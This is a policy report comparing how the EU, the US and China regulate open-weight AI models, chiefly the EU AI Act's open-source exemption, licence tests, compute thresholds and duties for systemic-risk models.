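# How governments regulate open-source and open-weight AI: the European Union, the United States, China and others compared

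## Open-weight models and the points at which law can apply to them

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download and run. People can use a closed model only through servers that the developer or a partner controls. Governments disagree about how much this difference should matter in law. The European Union exempts open-source models from some paperwork but keeps safety duties for the most powerful ones. United States federal policy excludes American open models from the government's pre-release review. China regulates the services that companies offer to the public and has begun to control exports of AI technology. All of them face the same practical difficulty, because much AI regulation places duties on the developer, and a developer that has published its weights no longer controls what people do with them.

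### What weights are

A language model turns text into numbers, runs them through a long series of multiplications and additions, and predicts the text that comes next. The weights are the fixed numbers in that calculation. No programmer chooses them; training starts from roughly random values and adjusts them slightly after each batch of example text to improve the predictions. *Beyond the Binary*, a report from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), describes the weights as the result of a very resource-intensive process that captures what the model has learned. Anyone who downloads the weights gets that result without paying for the training.

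Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 3 trillion parameters (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). Moonshot unveiled the model in late October 2026 but initially withheld the weights. It released them on 4 November, according to Raschka (2026) in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* Kimi K3.1 Pro was therefore a closed model for a week and a half before it became an open-weight one, with no change to the weights themselves.

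### What a person can do with a downloaded model

Someone who uses a closed model sends text to a company's computers and gets an answer. The company can record and screen the exchange, refuse the request, close the user's account or replace the model. The developer can do none of these things when people download a model's weights and run it themselves.

Users can run an open-weight model privately on their own machines, paying only for hardware and electricity, or choose among companies that host it. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) lists this choice as one of the main advantages over closed models, which tie customers to one provider's infrastructure and fees.

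The user can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new data to change its behaviour or skills. A hospital might do this with its own records without the records leaving the building. Fine-tuning is common. The revised text of *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) reports that Hugging Face, the best-known website for publishing models, had counted more than 150,000 published derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models by August 2026.

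Fine-tuning can also remove a model's refusals. Developers guard against misuse by training the model to decline certain requests and by adding separate software that filters its inputs and outputs. Anyone who holds the weights can run the model without the filters, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes disabling them as trivial. Removing the trained refusals takes some work, but Özcan and colleagues describe the cost and effort as minimal. They also cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training through fine-tuning that looked harmless, and standard tests often failed to detect the change.

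Users can also keep their copies of an open-weight model. If the developer finds a dangerous flaw, it can publish a corrected version and ask people to switch, but the old copies still work and their owners can pass them on. The developer of a closed model can remove it from its servers the same day.

In practice, size limits these freedoms. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3.1 Pro would fill about three terabytes, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory, so most people who use the largest open models will rent them from a host. Mozilla and the research firm SlashData surveyed 1,411 developers for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), and the difficulty they named most often was infrastructure and computing costs (27%). People also need other tools to use the weights. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (2026), a study of the programs people use to run models locally,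 lists registries, file formats, conversion scripts and the software that executes the model. A law could apply to the people and companies that supply these tools.

Distillation is a related technique in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. It does not require access to the other model's weights, so it can transfer some of a closed model's abilities to an open one. Keeping weights private therefore only partly limits the spread of a model's abilities.

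### Degrees of openness

Developers who publish weights differ in what else they publish. Many include only the software needed to run the model. Some also release the code they used to prepare the data and train the model, and a few add the training data or a detailed account of it. People have called all of these releases "open source", and the label has legal consequences where a law gives open-source models special treatment.

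The strictest widely known standard comes from the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit body that also maintains the definition of open-source software. Under version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition, anyone must be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, to study how it works, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes. To make those freedoms usable the developer must supply:

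- the parameters, including the weights;
- the complete source code for training and running the system, including the code that processed and filtered the data;
- "data information", detailed enough that a skilled person could build a substantially equivalent system.

To provide data information, the developer has to describe everything it trained on, list the public data and where to find it, and list the data that others can obtain from third parties, including for a fee. It may withhold data that it cannot lawfully share, provided it describes them. In its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, the Open Source Initiative defends this exception by citing medical AI, where privacy law forbids sharing patient records. Some critics want every training example published, because without them nobody can fully reproduce or audit a model. The organisation replies that such a rule would confine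 open-source AI to a tiny niche of systems that need only open data.

An opposing objection is that weights under a free licence, with code for fine-tuning, are already open source. Open-source software comes with source code because programmers change it in that form. People who want to change a language model usually fine-tune existing weights and rarely train a new model from scratch, which costs far more. The Open Source Initiative concedes part of the point, accepting that practitioners do not necessarily use the training data when they modify a trained model.

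The Open Source Initiative's article of September 2026 therefore emphasises the ability to study a model. It argues that a user who has only the weights can inspect only part of what produced an answer when trying to work out why the model gave it or whether to trust it. Its example is Olmo, a language model from the research institute Ai2. Researchers inserted new information into Olmo's training data and watched the model memorise and forget it, which they could do only because Ai2 had released the full dataset and intermediate versions of the model. The argument is persuasive for research and auditing. The further claim, that having only the weights limits modification, is harder to reconcile with the 150,000 derivatives of Qwen, though a user without the data and code cannot change how the original model was trained.

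Few prominent models meet the standard. Volunteers who tested the definition passed Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5. They failed Grok, Meta's Llama 2, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral for missing components, unsuitable legal terms or both. The Open Source Initiative says these results are not certifications. In August 2026 Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the required data information. By contrast, a public consortium in Switzerland has released a national model with weights, data and training code.

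Where a lawmaker should draw the line depends on the purpose of the rule. If the aim is to reward transparency, the code, data and licence all matter, and the licence is part of the EU's test for its exemption. If the aim is to prevent misuse, the weights matter most, because anyone who has them can repurpose the model even if the licence forbids it. Özcan and colleagues give the example of Meta, whose licence prohibited military use but whose models Chinese military researchers allegedly used anyway.

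### Training compute

Laws also need a way to tell a very capable model from a modest one, preferably before release. Several of them use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that went into training the model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The usual estimate for a language model is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is the training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, the words or pieces of words in the training text. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for a large database of AI models, explains the factor of six. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much again, so the total is six.

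Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text takes an estimated 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) FLOP, or about 7 × 10^23. This exceeds the 10^23 FLOP that the European Commission's *General FAQ* gives as a sign that a model which generates language or images is a "general-purpose AI model" under EU law. It is about a fourteenth of the 10^25 FLOP above which EU law presumes "systemic risk", and less than a hundredth of the 10^26 FLOP threshold usual in American state laws.

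The formula holds for dense models, which use every parameter to process each token. Many large models now use a "mixture of experts" design that activates only some parameters at a time, and for these Epoch AI counts only the active ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro activates about 104 billion of its 3 trillion parameters per token, according to Moonshot figures in *K3.1 Pro让了一只手，仍吊打GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published by the Chinese technology publication 字母榜. Using all 3 trillion in the formula would overstate the model's compute almost thirtyfold.

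A developer can also estimate compute from the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reached. In the annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), this method gives 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP for a language model with 1 billion parameters, after 370,000 hours of chip time. That model has an eighth as many parameters as the one in the example above but took nearly as much compute, so the number of parameters alone is a poor guide to compute.

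Which compute counts toward a model's total is partly a legal choice. To decide whether a model has systemic risk, the European Commission counts all compute that contributes to its capabilities, including fine-tuning before release and the generation of training data that the developer keeps private. It excludes the compute used to train the "parent" model in distillation. A distilled model can therefore get much of its capability from a parent trained with a lot of compute and still have a low count of its own. The Commission accepts estimates within a 30% margin of error.

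### Six points at which a law can apply

Between the start of training and somebody's use of the finished model there are six points at which a government can place a duty or a prohibition:

1. Training: the developer that runs the training is responsible, and in some proposals also the cloud company that rents out the chips.
2. Publication: the developer that releases the weights is responsible; EU law calls it the "provider" when it places a model on the EU market.
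3. Hosting: the websites that offer the weights for download are responsible, and the cloud companies that run the model for customers.
4. Modification: the person or company that fine-tunes or otherwise alters the model is responsible (the "downstream modifier").
5. Use: the business that builds the model into a product is responsible, and so is the person or organisation that puts it to work.
6. Export: whoever sends weights, chips or technical knowledge to another country is responsible.

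With a closed model, one company and its cloud partners usually control the first three points. Customers fine-tune the model on the company's systems, if it allows this, and the company can watch for misuse. An open-weight model separates these roles. The developer answers for training and publication, but after that the law may have to reach thousands of strangers in many countries. This is a reason to impose duties before publication, while one identifiable party can still test the model or decide not to release it. The drawback is that the developer must then answer for uses it cannot foresee.

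Hosting looks like the most convenient point at which to apply the law after a model's release, because the field is concentrated. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* describes Hugging Face as close to an "obligatory passage point" for open models. Governments could also work through the large cloud companies, for example by requiring them to check their customers' identities, as Egan and Heim have proposed for advanced AI development. But *Beyond Training* (2026), which reviews that proposal, warns that a regime aimed only at the biggest clouds would miss open-weight models, which people can run on smaller services or their own machines.

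Lawmakers have to decide how large a modification makes someone responsible for the resulting model. The EU's indicative test is whether the modifier used more than a third of the original model's training compute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. For the 8-billion-parameter model above, the threshold would be fine-tuning on about 5 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning on a billion tokens, already a large job for a hobbyist, would use 1/15,000 of the original compute.

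Duties at the point of use have the advantage of falling on people who know what the model is for. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes how the EU's AI Act divides responsibility among providers of models, providers of systems built on them, and "deployers" who use those systems. The model providers generally have the most expertise, while the other two can better understand the setting. That division works less well when someone misuses a model in private, since there may be no one else to notice.

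### Why governments care now

According to Raschka, the leading open-weight model in early December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model about three months behind the best closed models available to the public, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Mozilla reports that Chinese models made up seven of the ten most used in August, by volume of text, on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models. Chinese developers also have commercial reasons to keep publishing their weights. When Moonshot launched an earlier model, Kimi K3, in July, demand exceeded its computing capacity within three days and it stopped taking new subscribers. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) argues that publishing the weights lets the model spread on other companies' machines. American and European authorities have little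 say over how a company in Beijing trains its models, but they can set conditions for offering those models in their own markets, regulate those who host, modify or use them within their borders, or restrict the chips that the company may buy. The Chinese government can decide whether the weights leave the country at all.

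## The European Union's exemption for open-source models

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) places duties on anyone who puts a general-purpose AI model on the European market, free or paid, but lifts some of them for open-source models. The reasons appear in recital 102, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's binding articles (reproduced on ai-act-law.eu). It says that models people can freely use, modify and share help research and can bring "significant growth opportunities for the Union economy". According to the same recital, a general-purpose model offers "high levels of transparency and openness" if its developer publishes the weights and information on its architecture and use. Regulators can download such a model and examine it themselves, so they have less need for documentation describing it.

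Recital 104 limits this argument. An open release does not necessarily reveal much about the training data or how the developer complied with copyright law, so the developer must still account for both. The exemption also does not cover models that may present systemic risk. The EU's case for the exemption is therefore based only on the information an open release provides, and does not depend on open models being safer than closed ones.

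### What the exemption removes and what it leaves

Article 53 of the Act gives every provider of a general-purpose model four main duties, and Article 54 adds a fifth for providers outside the EU. Articles 53(2) and 54(6) remove three of these five duties for providers of qualifying open models.

| Duty | Qualifying open model |
|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities (Article 53(1)(a)) | Exempt |
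| Give information to companies that build the model into their systems (53(1)(b)) | Exempt |
| Appoint an authorised representative in the EU (54) | Exempt |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law (53(1)(c)) | Still applies |
| Publish a summary of the training content (53(1)(d)) | Still applies |

The largest item is the technical documentation, which, according to the European Commission, covers the model's architecture, its training process, the data used for training and testing, the computing resources and the energy consumed. The authorities see it only on request. The authorised representative is a person or company in the EU whom the authorities can contact in addition to the provider or instead of it, according to the copy of Article 54 at artificialintelligenceact.eu. A Chinese or American developer that qualifies for the exemption can therefore publish a model in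 Europe without appointing anyone there to deal with the authorities.

EU law lets copyright owners opt their works out of text and data mining, and a provider's copyright policy must include a way of finding and respecting those opt-outs. The Commission issued a template for the public summary in July 2025. Providers use it to list the main datasets and, if they scraped the web, the domains that supplied the most content.

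The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. For models below that level, the duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the EU market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Many open models of that generation have incomplete records of their training data. The Commission does not expect providers of these older models to retrain them, or to recover missing information about the data if that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Providers must use the copyright policy and the summary to disclose and justify the gaps.

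Some people who publish weights do not need the exemption because the Act does not apply to them. Its definition of "making available on the market" covers only supply "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not the supplier charges for it. The Act also excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Both provisions appear in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Act probably does not cover a student who uploads a model as a hobby, but it probably does cover a company that gives weights away to attract customers.

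### The Commission's test

Article 53(2) describes a qualifying model in one sentence and leaves "free and open-source licence" undefined. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 give more detail. The Commission will base its enforcement on them, but they do not bind providers, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission has reserved the right to amend or withdraw the guidelines, but its *Article 53* page, which gives the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, still refers readers to them.

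The licence must grant four rights, and a licence that lacks any one of them fails:

- Access: anyone can obtain the model without paying. The provider may verify users for safety or security, as long as it does not discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin.
- Use: the provider gives up its power to restrict use through intellectual property rights or to charge for it. It may still require attribution, and may require people who pass the model on to keep the same or comparable terms.
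- Modification: anyone can alter the model, again without payment or other restrictions.
- Distribution: anyone can pass on the model or an altered version. Unless the original licence requires comparable terms, that version can be proprietary.

According to the European Commission, a licence does not qualify for the exemption if, for example, it limits use to research or non-commercial purposes, forbids redistribution, requires a further licence once a product passes a certain number of users, or requires separate commercial licences for specific uses.

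The guidelines allow a licence to include "specific, safety-oriented terms" against uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. These terms must be proportionate to the risk and based on objective criteria that do not unfairly single out particular users. The guidelines also say earlier that only conditions on attribution and the terms of redistribution are acceptable, and they do not reconcile the two passages. The natural reading is that safety terms are an exception to that rule.

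The rules on money are harder to apply. Recital 103 denies the exemption to components that their suppliers provide "against a price or otherwise monetised", including through technical support or other services. Posting a model on an open repository does not count as monetisation in itself. In the guidelines the Commission counts each of these arrangements as monetisation:

- free academic use combined with payment for commercial or large-scale use;
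- paid support without which the model would not work, or which users must buy to get access;
- hosting the model only on the provider's own site, where users pay or see paid advertisements;
- collecting personal data as a condition of access, except strictly for the model's security.

The Commission allows optional paid services, such as premium versions, plug-ins and update systems, if the free model remains fully usable without them. It also disregards transactions between microenterprises, which EU law defines as businesses with fewer than ten staff and at most €2 million in annual turnover or assets.

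This reading favours the usual business model of open-weight companies, which publish the weights and sell access to the same model on their own servers. The Commission treats the paid service as optional because customers can run the model elsewhere. Recital 103 could support a stricter view, since it mentions monetisation through services "including through a software platform". A court that read those words literally could exclude most commercial developers from the exemption. The Commission's reading fits the purpose of the provision better, because selling hosting does not make the published weights less transparent.

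Recital 103 allows the use of personal data to improve security, compatibility or interoperability, but the guidelines allow it only for security. This affects "gated" downloads, which require people to fill in a form. Meta, for example, has asked people downloading its Llama models for their name, date of birth, country and affiliation. A provider with such a form would need to show that it collects the answers only for security and gains nothing commercially from them.

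Finally, the provider must publish the model's weights and information on its architecture and use. The information on use must cover at least the kinds of input and output the model handles, its capabilities and limitations, and what someone needs to build it into a system. The AI Act does not require training code, but the Open Source Initiative's definition does, so a model can be open source under the Act and still fail that definition. The Open Source Initiative also allows developers to charge money, so a fully documented model that its developer sells could meet the definition but lose the EU exemption.

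### The test applied to five licences

Apache 2.0 and MIT, standard software licences that many developers also use for models, both meet the exemption's licensing condition. Alibaba has released Qwen models under Apache 2.0, and DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, published its R1 model under MIT. Apache 2.0 grants a "perpetual, worldwide, non-exclusive, no-charge, royalty-free, irrevocable copyright license", and MIT lets people deal in the software "without restriction". The licences' remaining conditions mostly require users to keep notices and, under Apache, to state changes. The provider must still meet the exemption's conditions on monetisation and published information, so a developer that uploaded weights under MIT without describing the model's limitations would not yet qualify.

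Meta's licence for Llama 4 does not meet the exemption's conditions as the Commission reads them. It requires a company to ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta may refuse, if the company's products had "greater than 700 million monthly active users in the preceding calendar month" when the model came out. The Commission's example of a disqualifying user threshold matches this clause almost exactly. The guidelines require the rights to extend to anyone, so Meta could not defend the clause by arguing that it affects only a handful of companies and leaves everyone else with all four rights. The licence also withholds the multimodal Llama 4 models from people and companies based in the EU, which is hard to reconcile with a right of access for all.

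Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2 is a more arguable case, but it probably qualifies. Moonshot released the model in July 2025 under what it calls a Modified MIT License, which requires commercial products with more than 100 million monthly active users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue to "prominently display 'Kimi K2'" in the user interface. The guidelines disqualify restrictions that depend on the number of users, and a strict reader would count this as one. However, the guidelines disqualify them because they take rights away, and Moonshot's licence does not make large companies ask permission or pay. Recital 102 also expressly allows a licence to require credit for the original provider, although a compulsory brand name on the screen goes further than the copyright notice that the Commission seems to have had in mind.

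Moonshot sets the terms of each release separately, so this result may not apply to Kimi K3.1 Pro. That model's licence may not matter anyway, because a model above the systemic-risk threshold cannot qualify for the exemption under any licence. With 104 billion active parameters, Kimi K3.1 Pro would cross the threshold if it were trained on about 16 trillion tokens.

CreativeML Open RAIL-M is a licence with use restrictions, best known from early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. It grants broad rights to use, change and share the model, but lists forbidden uses in an attachment. Several of these fit the Commission's allowance for safety terms, such as the ban on exploiting or harming minors. Others are doubtful, such as the ban on using the model "to provide medical advice and medical results interpretation", which covers even a hospital's carefully tested tool. The Commission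 asks for restrictions proportionate to the risk, and a ban on a whole field of legitimate work may not be. The licence also reserves the licensor's right to restrict, "remotely or otherwise", use that breaches its terms. A provider that relied on the exemption with this licence would be taking a legal risk, which it could reduce by deleting the broadest prohibitions.

A provider can still lawfully release a model that fails the test, but it has to write the documentation, share information with downstream companies and, if it is outside the EU, appoint a representative. This is a modest burden for a company as large as Meta but a heavier one for a small developer, which is one reason an unusual licence clause may not be worth including.

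### The "open-washing" criticism

Critics call it "open-washing" when a company advertises a model as open source but withholds much of what outsiders need to examine it. Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse of Radboud University connected this practice with the AI Act in *Rethinking open source generative AI* (2024). They surveyed more than 45 generative AI systems on fourteen dimensions of openness, including data, documentation, licensing and access. Many of the systems advertised as open source were at best open-weight, and many developers disclosed little about their training data. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse warned against treating a single feature, such as the licence, as proof of openness. If a licence reduces a company's legal obligations, the company has a reason to choose that licence and disclose nothing else.

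Defenders of the exemption can point out that even providers of models under Apache 2.0 must publish a summary of the training content, which is the duty most relevant to this complaint. The Commission's guidelines also exclude the Llama licence, which critics of open-washing often cite. And providers gain little from a misleading label, since the exemption removes only the documentation duties and the need to appoint a representative.

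The reply is convincing about training data but less so about the rest. The technical documentation would record a model's energy consumption and the results of the tests its developer ran before release, and nobody can work out either from the weights. Recital 102 treats published weights and a description of the architecture as high transparency, which assumes that they replace this documentation, but they replace only part of it. The exemption mainly affects the authorities, who can no longer count on the provider having written the documentation. Outsiders lose little directly, because the documentation goes only to the authorities.

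### Open-source systems and the AI Omnibus

Article 2(12) contains a separate exemption for AI systems. The Act does not apply to systems released under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk, involve practices that Article 5 prohibits or are covered by the transparency rules in Article 50. A system is a usable application, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants, and a model is the component inside it. Under Recital 97, a model becomes a system only with further components, such as a user interface.

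Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024), a guide from an international law firm, calls the scope of this exemption "surprisingly limited". Much of the limitation comes from Article 50, which still applies to open-source systems that converse with people or generate synthetic text, images, audio or video. These include most applications built on a generative model. The provider of an open-source chatbot, for example, must still let users know they are talking to a machine. An open-source program that sorts photographs on someone's computer would ordinarily be exempt.

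inno3, a French consultancy on open source, goes further and describes the exclusion of open systems as "largely formal", because the copyright policy and the training summary remain. Those two duties attach to general-purpose models, however, and a developer who publishes a small open-source system without such a model does escape them. The objection has more force for a company that trains a general-purpose model and publishes an application with it, since the exemption for the system does nothing to lighten the duties on the model.

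*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), usually called the AI Omnibus, amended the Act in July 2026. It left Articles 2(12), 53 and 54(6) unchanged but altered some of the rules that apply to open systems despite Article 2(12). The most important change took effect on 2 December 2026, when Article 5 began to prohibit AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Open-source developers have no exemption from Article 5.

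A developer breaches the new ban if the system's intended purpose is to produce such material, or if the system can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it "without requiring significant technical modification" and the developer has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent this. The regulation's twelfth recital lists possible measures, including data cleaning, refusal training, content filters and abuse detection. An open-weight developer can build the first two into the model, but filters and abuse detection mostly require control of the servers running it, which the developer gives up by publishing the weights. However, under the recital, the duty to correct misuse depends on what is reasonable for the system, taking into account its "release and distribution strategy (such as open-source releases)".

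The difficult case is an image model that refuses such requests until a user fine-tunes it. If fine-tuning counts as a significant technical modification, the original developer is not responsible for the result. But removing a model's refusals can take little effort, and the Omnibus does not define "significant". How the term is interpreted will determine what people who publish image models must do to comply with the ban. It is also unclear when a weights file with no interface counts as a "system".

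The same regulation postponed several deadlines. Providers of systems that generate synthetic content had until 2 December 2026 to mark the output as artificial if their systems were on the market before 2 August 2026. The rules for high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Open-source developers of high-risk systems get the same extra time as other developers.

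The amended Article 25(4) is less conspicuous but may cause open-model developers more trouble. It requires companies that supply AI models, tools or components for a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's provider on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. It exempts suppliers of open-source components "other than general-purpose AI models". Recital 89 explains this exemption and encourages developers of the exempt components to publish standard documentation such as model cards. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* counts the exemption as one of the Act's four for open source, together with Articles 2(12), 53(2) and 54(6).

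Under Article 53(2), developers of open general-purpose models do not have to give information to downstream companies, but Article 25(4) appears to require it when one of those companies builds a high-risk system. A developer may not know who has downloaded the model. One could argue that it has not "supplied" anything to a company that took a copy from a public website, but this is not in the text. The Omnibus also made breaches of Article 25(4) subject to fines.

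### Product liability and cyber-resilience

The Commission says its guidelines apply only to the AI Act and not to other EU laws, "including on liability". A developer that passes the licence test therefore also has to check two other laws that have their own rules for free and open-source software.

The new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and member states must write it into national law by then. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they were not at fault, and it counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Victims can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied "outside the course of a commercial activity".

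If a volunteer group publishes an open model and a manufacturer builds it into a home medical device, a patient injured by a fault in the model can sue the manufacturer but not the group. If a company supplied the model commercially, the patient may be able to sue that company too. Under the recitals, software is commercial when its supplier asks for a price, or for personal data that it uses for more than security, compatibility or interoperability. Free weights from a company that earns its money by hosting the model are a borderline case, because the company can argue that it asks nothing for the download, while an injured person can argue that the free release is part of its business. The directive also excludes mere information from the definition of a product, so a court may have to decide whether a file of weights is software or information.

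The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for products with digital elements, which include software. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since 11 September 2026, and most of the other duties apply from 11 December 2027. The law covers open-source software only when someone supplies it commercially, and the recitals treat software that its manufacturer does not monetise as non-commercial. They also list signs of an intention to monetise, such as providing a software platform through which the manufacturer sells other services. An open-weight company that sells hosting fits that description more closely than the Commission's guidelines under the AI Act would suggest.

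The Cyber Resilience Act creates a separate category, the "open-source software steward", for foundations and similar bodies that give sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use. Stewards must have a cybersecurity policy, cooperate with the authorities and meet limited reporting duties, but they do not face administrative fines. The AI Act has no equivalent category, so a non-profit that trains a general-purpose model is either a provider, with the ordinary duties except those the exemption removes, or outside the Act because its activity is not commercial.

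The Cyber Resilience Act also defines software as computer code, and its definition of free and open-source software requires openly shared source code. A developer that publishes weights under Apache 2.0 without sharing its training code can meet the AI Act's test but may not meet this definition. If the release consists only of weights, the Cyber Resilience Act may not cover it, because weights are numbers that a program reads. The program that runs the model is clearly software, and its developer has to check whether it is supplied commercially.

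## European duties for the most powerful open models and for people who modify them

A model with systemic risk does not qualify for the EU's open-source exemption, whatever its licence. Its provider must meet the three duties that the exemption would otherwise remove, as well as four safety duties that apply only to these models.

The safety duties are easy to justify. Developers cannot learn whether a model could help a terrorist make a pathogen just by planning to publish its weights, and they can do much less about the danger once the weights are public. It is harder to explain why the most powerful open models lose their exemption from the documentation duties. Their weights are as visible as those of weaker models, so the transparency argument for the exemption applies to both. A better reason to require the documentation is that the authorities most need the provider's own test results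 when a model may be dangerous.

### How a model comes to have systemic risk

According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which gives the law as of 27 July 2026, a model belongs in the upper tier if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and presumes that a model has them when its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Commission must adjust that figure when technical progress requires it, but has not changed it so far.

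A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that its model will cross it, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page. Companies reserve chips long before training finishes, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total training compute before the main training run starts. A developer may have to report a model months before it decides whether to publish the weights.

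The provider can argue in the same notification that its model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk. It has to supply evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark results, and its duties continue while the European Commission considers the case. Under the Commission's guidelines, safeguards do not take a model out of the category, because they manage the risk without removing it. A provider has a better chance if it can show that its model is weaker than the leading ones. The Commission makes that comparison at the time of notification, so the standard rises as the leading models improve.

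A provider whose model was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP does not have to notify anyone or meet the safety duties unless the Commission designates the model. The Commission can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. The criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, the training compute, and the kinds of input and output. The European Commission's *Recital 111* page also lists the number of business and end users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. A provider with new reasons can ask for a reassessment once six months have passed since the designation.

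The number of parameters is one factor in designating a model as a systemic risk, not the legal test. The number of users is hard to measure for an open model, because the developer can count downloads from its own page but not the copies that other people pass on and run.

### Counting the compute

The formula C ≈ 6 × P × D gives clear results for two older open-weight models. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which it published in July 2024, on 15.6 trillion tokens:

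6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is almost four times the threshold. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3, published in December 2024, on 14.8 trillion tokens. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is a third of the threshold. Using all 671 billion parameters in the calculation would give about 6 × 10^25 FLOP and rank DeepSeek-V3 above the Llama model, which took more than ten times as much compute to train.

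Whether Kimi K3.1 Pro exceeds the threshold depends on how much text Moonshot trained it on. Two much smaller models in the annex to the Commission's guidelines were each trained on 36 trillion tokens. Training Kimi K3.1 Pro on the same amount would take about 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so it probably exceeds the threshold, but that token count is a guess, not a published figure.

Article 52 requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets. Neither the Commission's guidelines nor its FAQ names an open model as one of them. A statement from the drafters of the EU's code of practice on safety, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, gives three closed models as examples: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The result for Llama 3.1 is therefore a calculation, not an official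 classification. Meta also has until August 2027 to comply, because the model was on the market before August 2025. By then, Meta could plausibly argue that a model from 2024 no longer matches the most advanced ones.

The later deadline may also apply to some newer releases, because the European Commission treats every version that a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model. A company that improves an old model and publishes it under a new name in 2026 may therefore still have until August 2027 to comply.

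The formula covers only the training itself. To reach the legal total, a provider has to add some other computation and can leave some out:

| Counts toward the total | Does not count |
|---|---|
| Generating synthetic training data that is not publicly accessible, including samples the provider discards | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training behind any existing weights that the provider merges or starts from | Training the parent model used in distillation |
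| Fine-tuning before release | Safety tests, failed experiments and the training of auxiliary models |

The rule on distillation can keep a model below the threshold. Suppose a developer uses a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B to write a trillion tokens of private training text. At two operations per parameter for each token, this takes about 8 × 10^23 FLOP. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, including the new text, takes another 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The total of about 7 × 10^24 FLOP is below the threshold because the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP used to train the parent model do not count. They would count if the developer had started from the parent's weights. The Commission could still designate the distilled model, but it would have to find the model itself because the developer would have no duty to report it.

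### The added duties

Under Article 55, the provider of a model with systemic risk must:

- evaluate the model with standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it behave dangerously;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level;
- track serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against unauthorised access, theft and leakage.

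The Act gives little detail on how to do this. Most of the detail comes from the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which offers providers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Most of the relevant providers have signed the Code, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. A provider that has not signed must show that its own methods are adequate and can expect more requests for information. The Commission can fine providers, but it says its first choice is technical discussions with them.

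### How the Code applies to published weights

The Code does not forbid publishing weights, and it has no separate chapter for open-weight models. Signatories must examine at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and the manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. For each danger, they define measurable capability levels and explain which risks they consider acceptable. They may release the model only if its risks are acceptable by those criteria.

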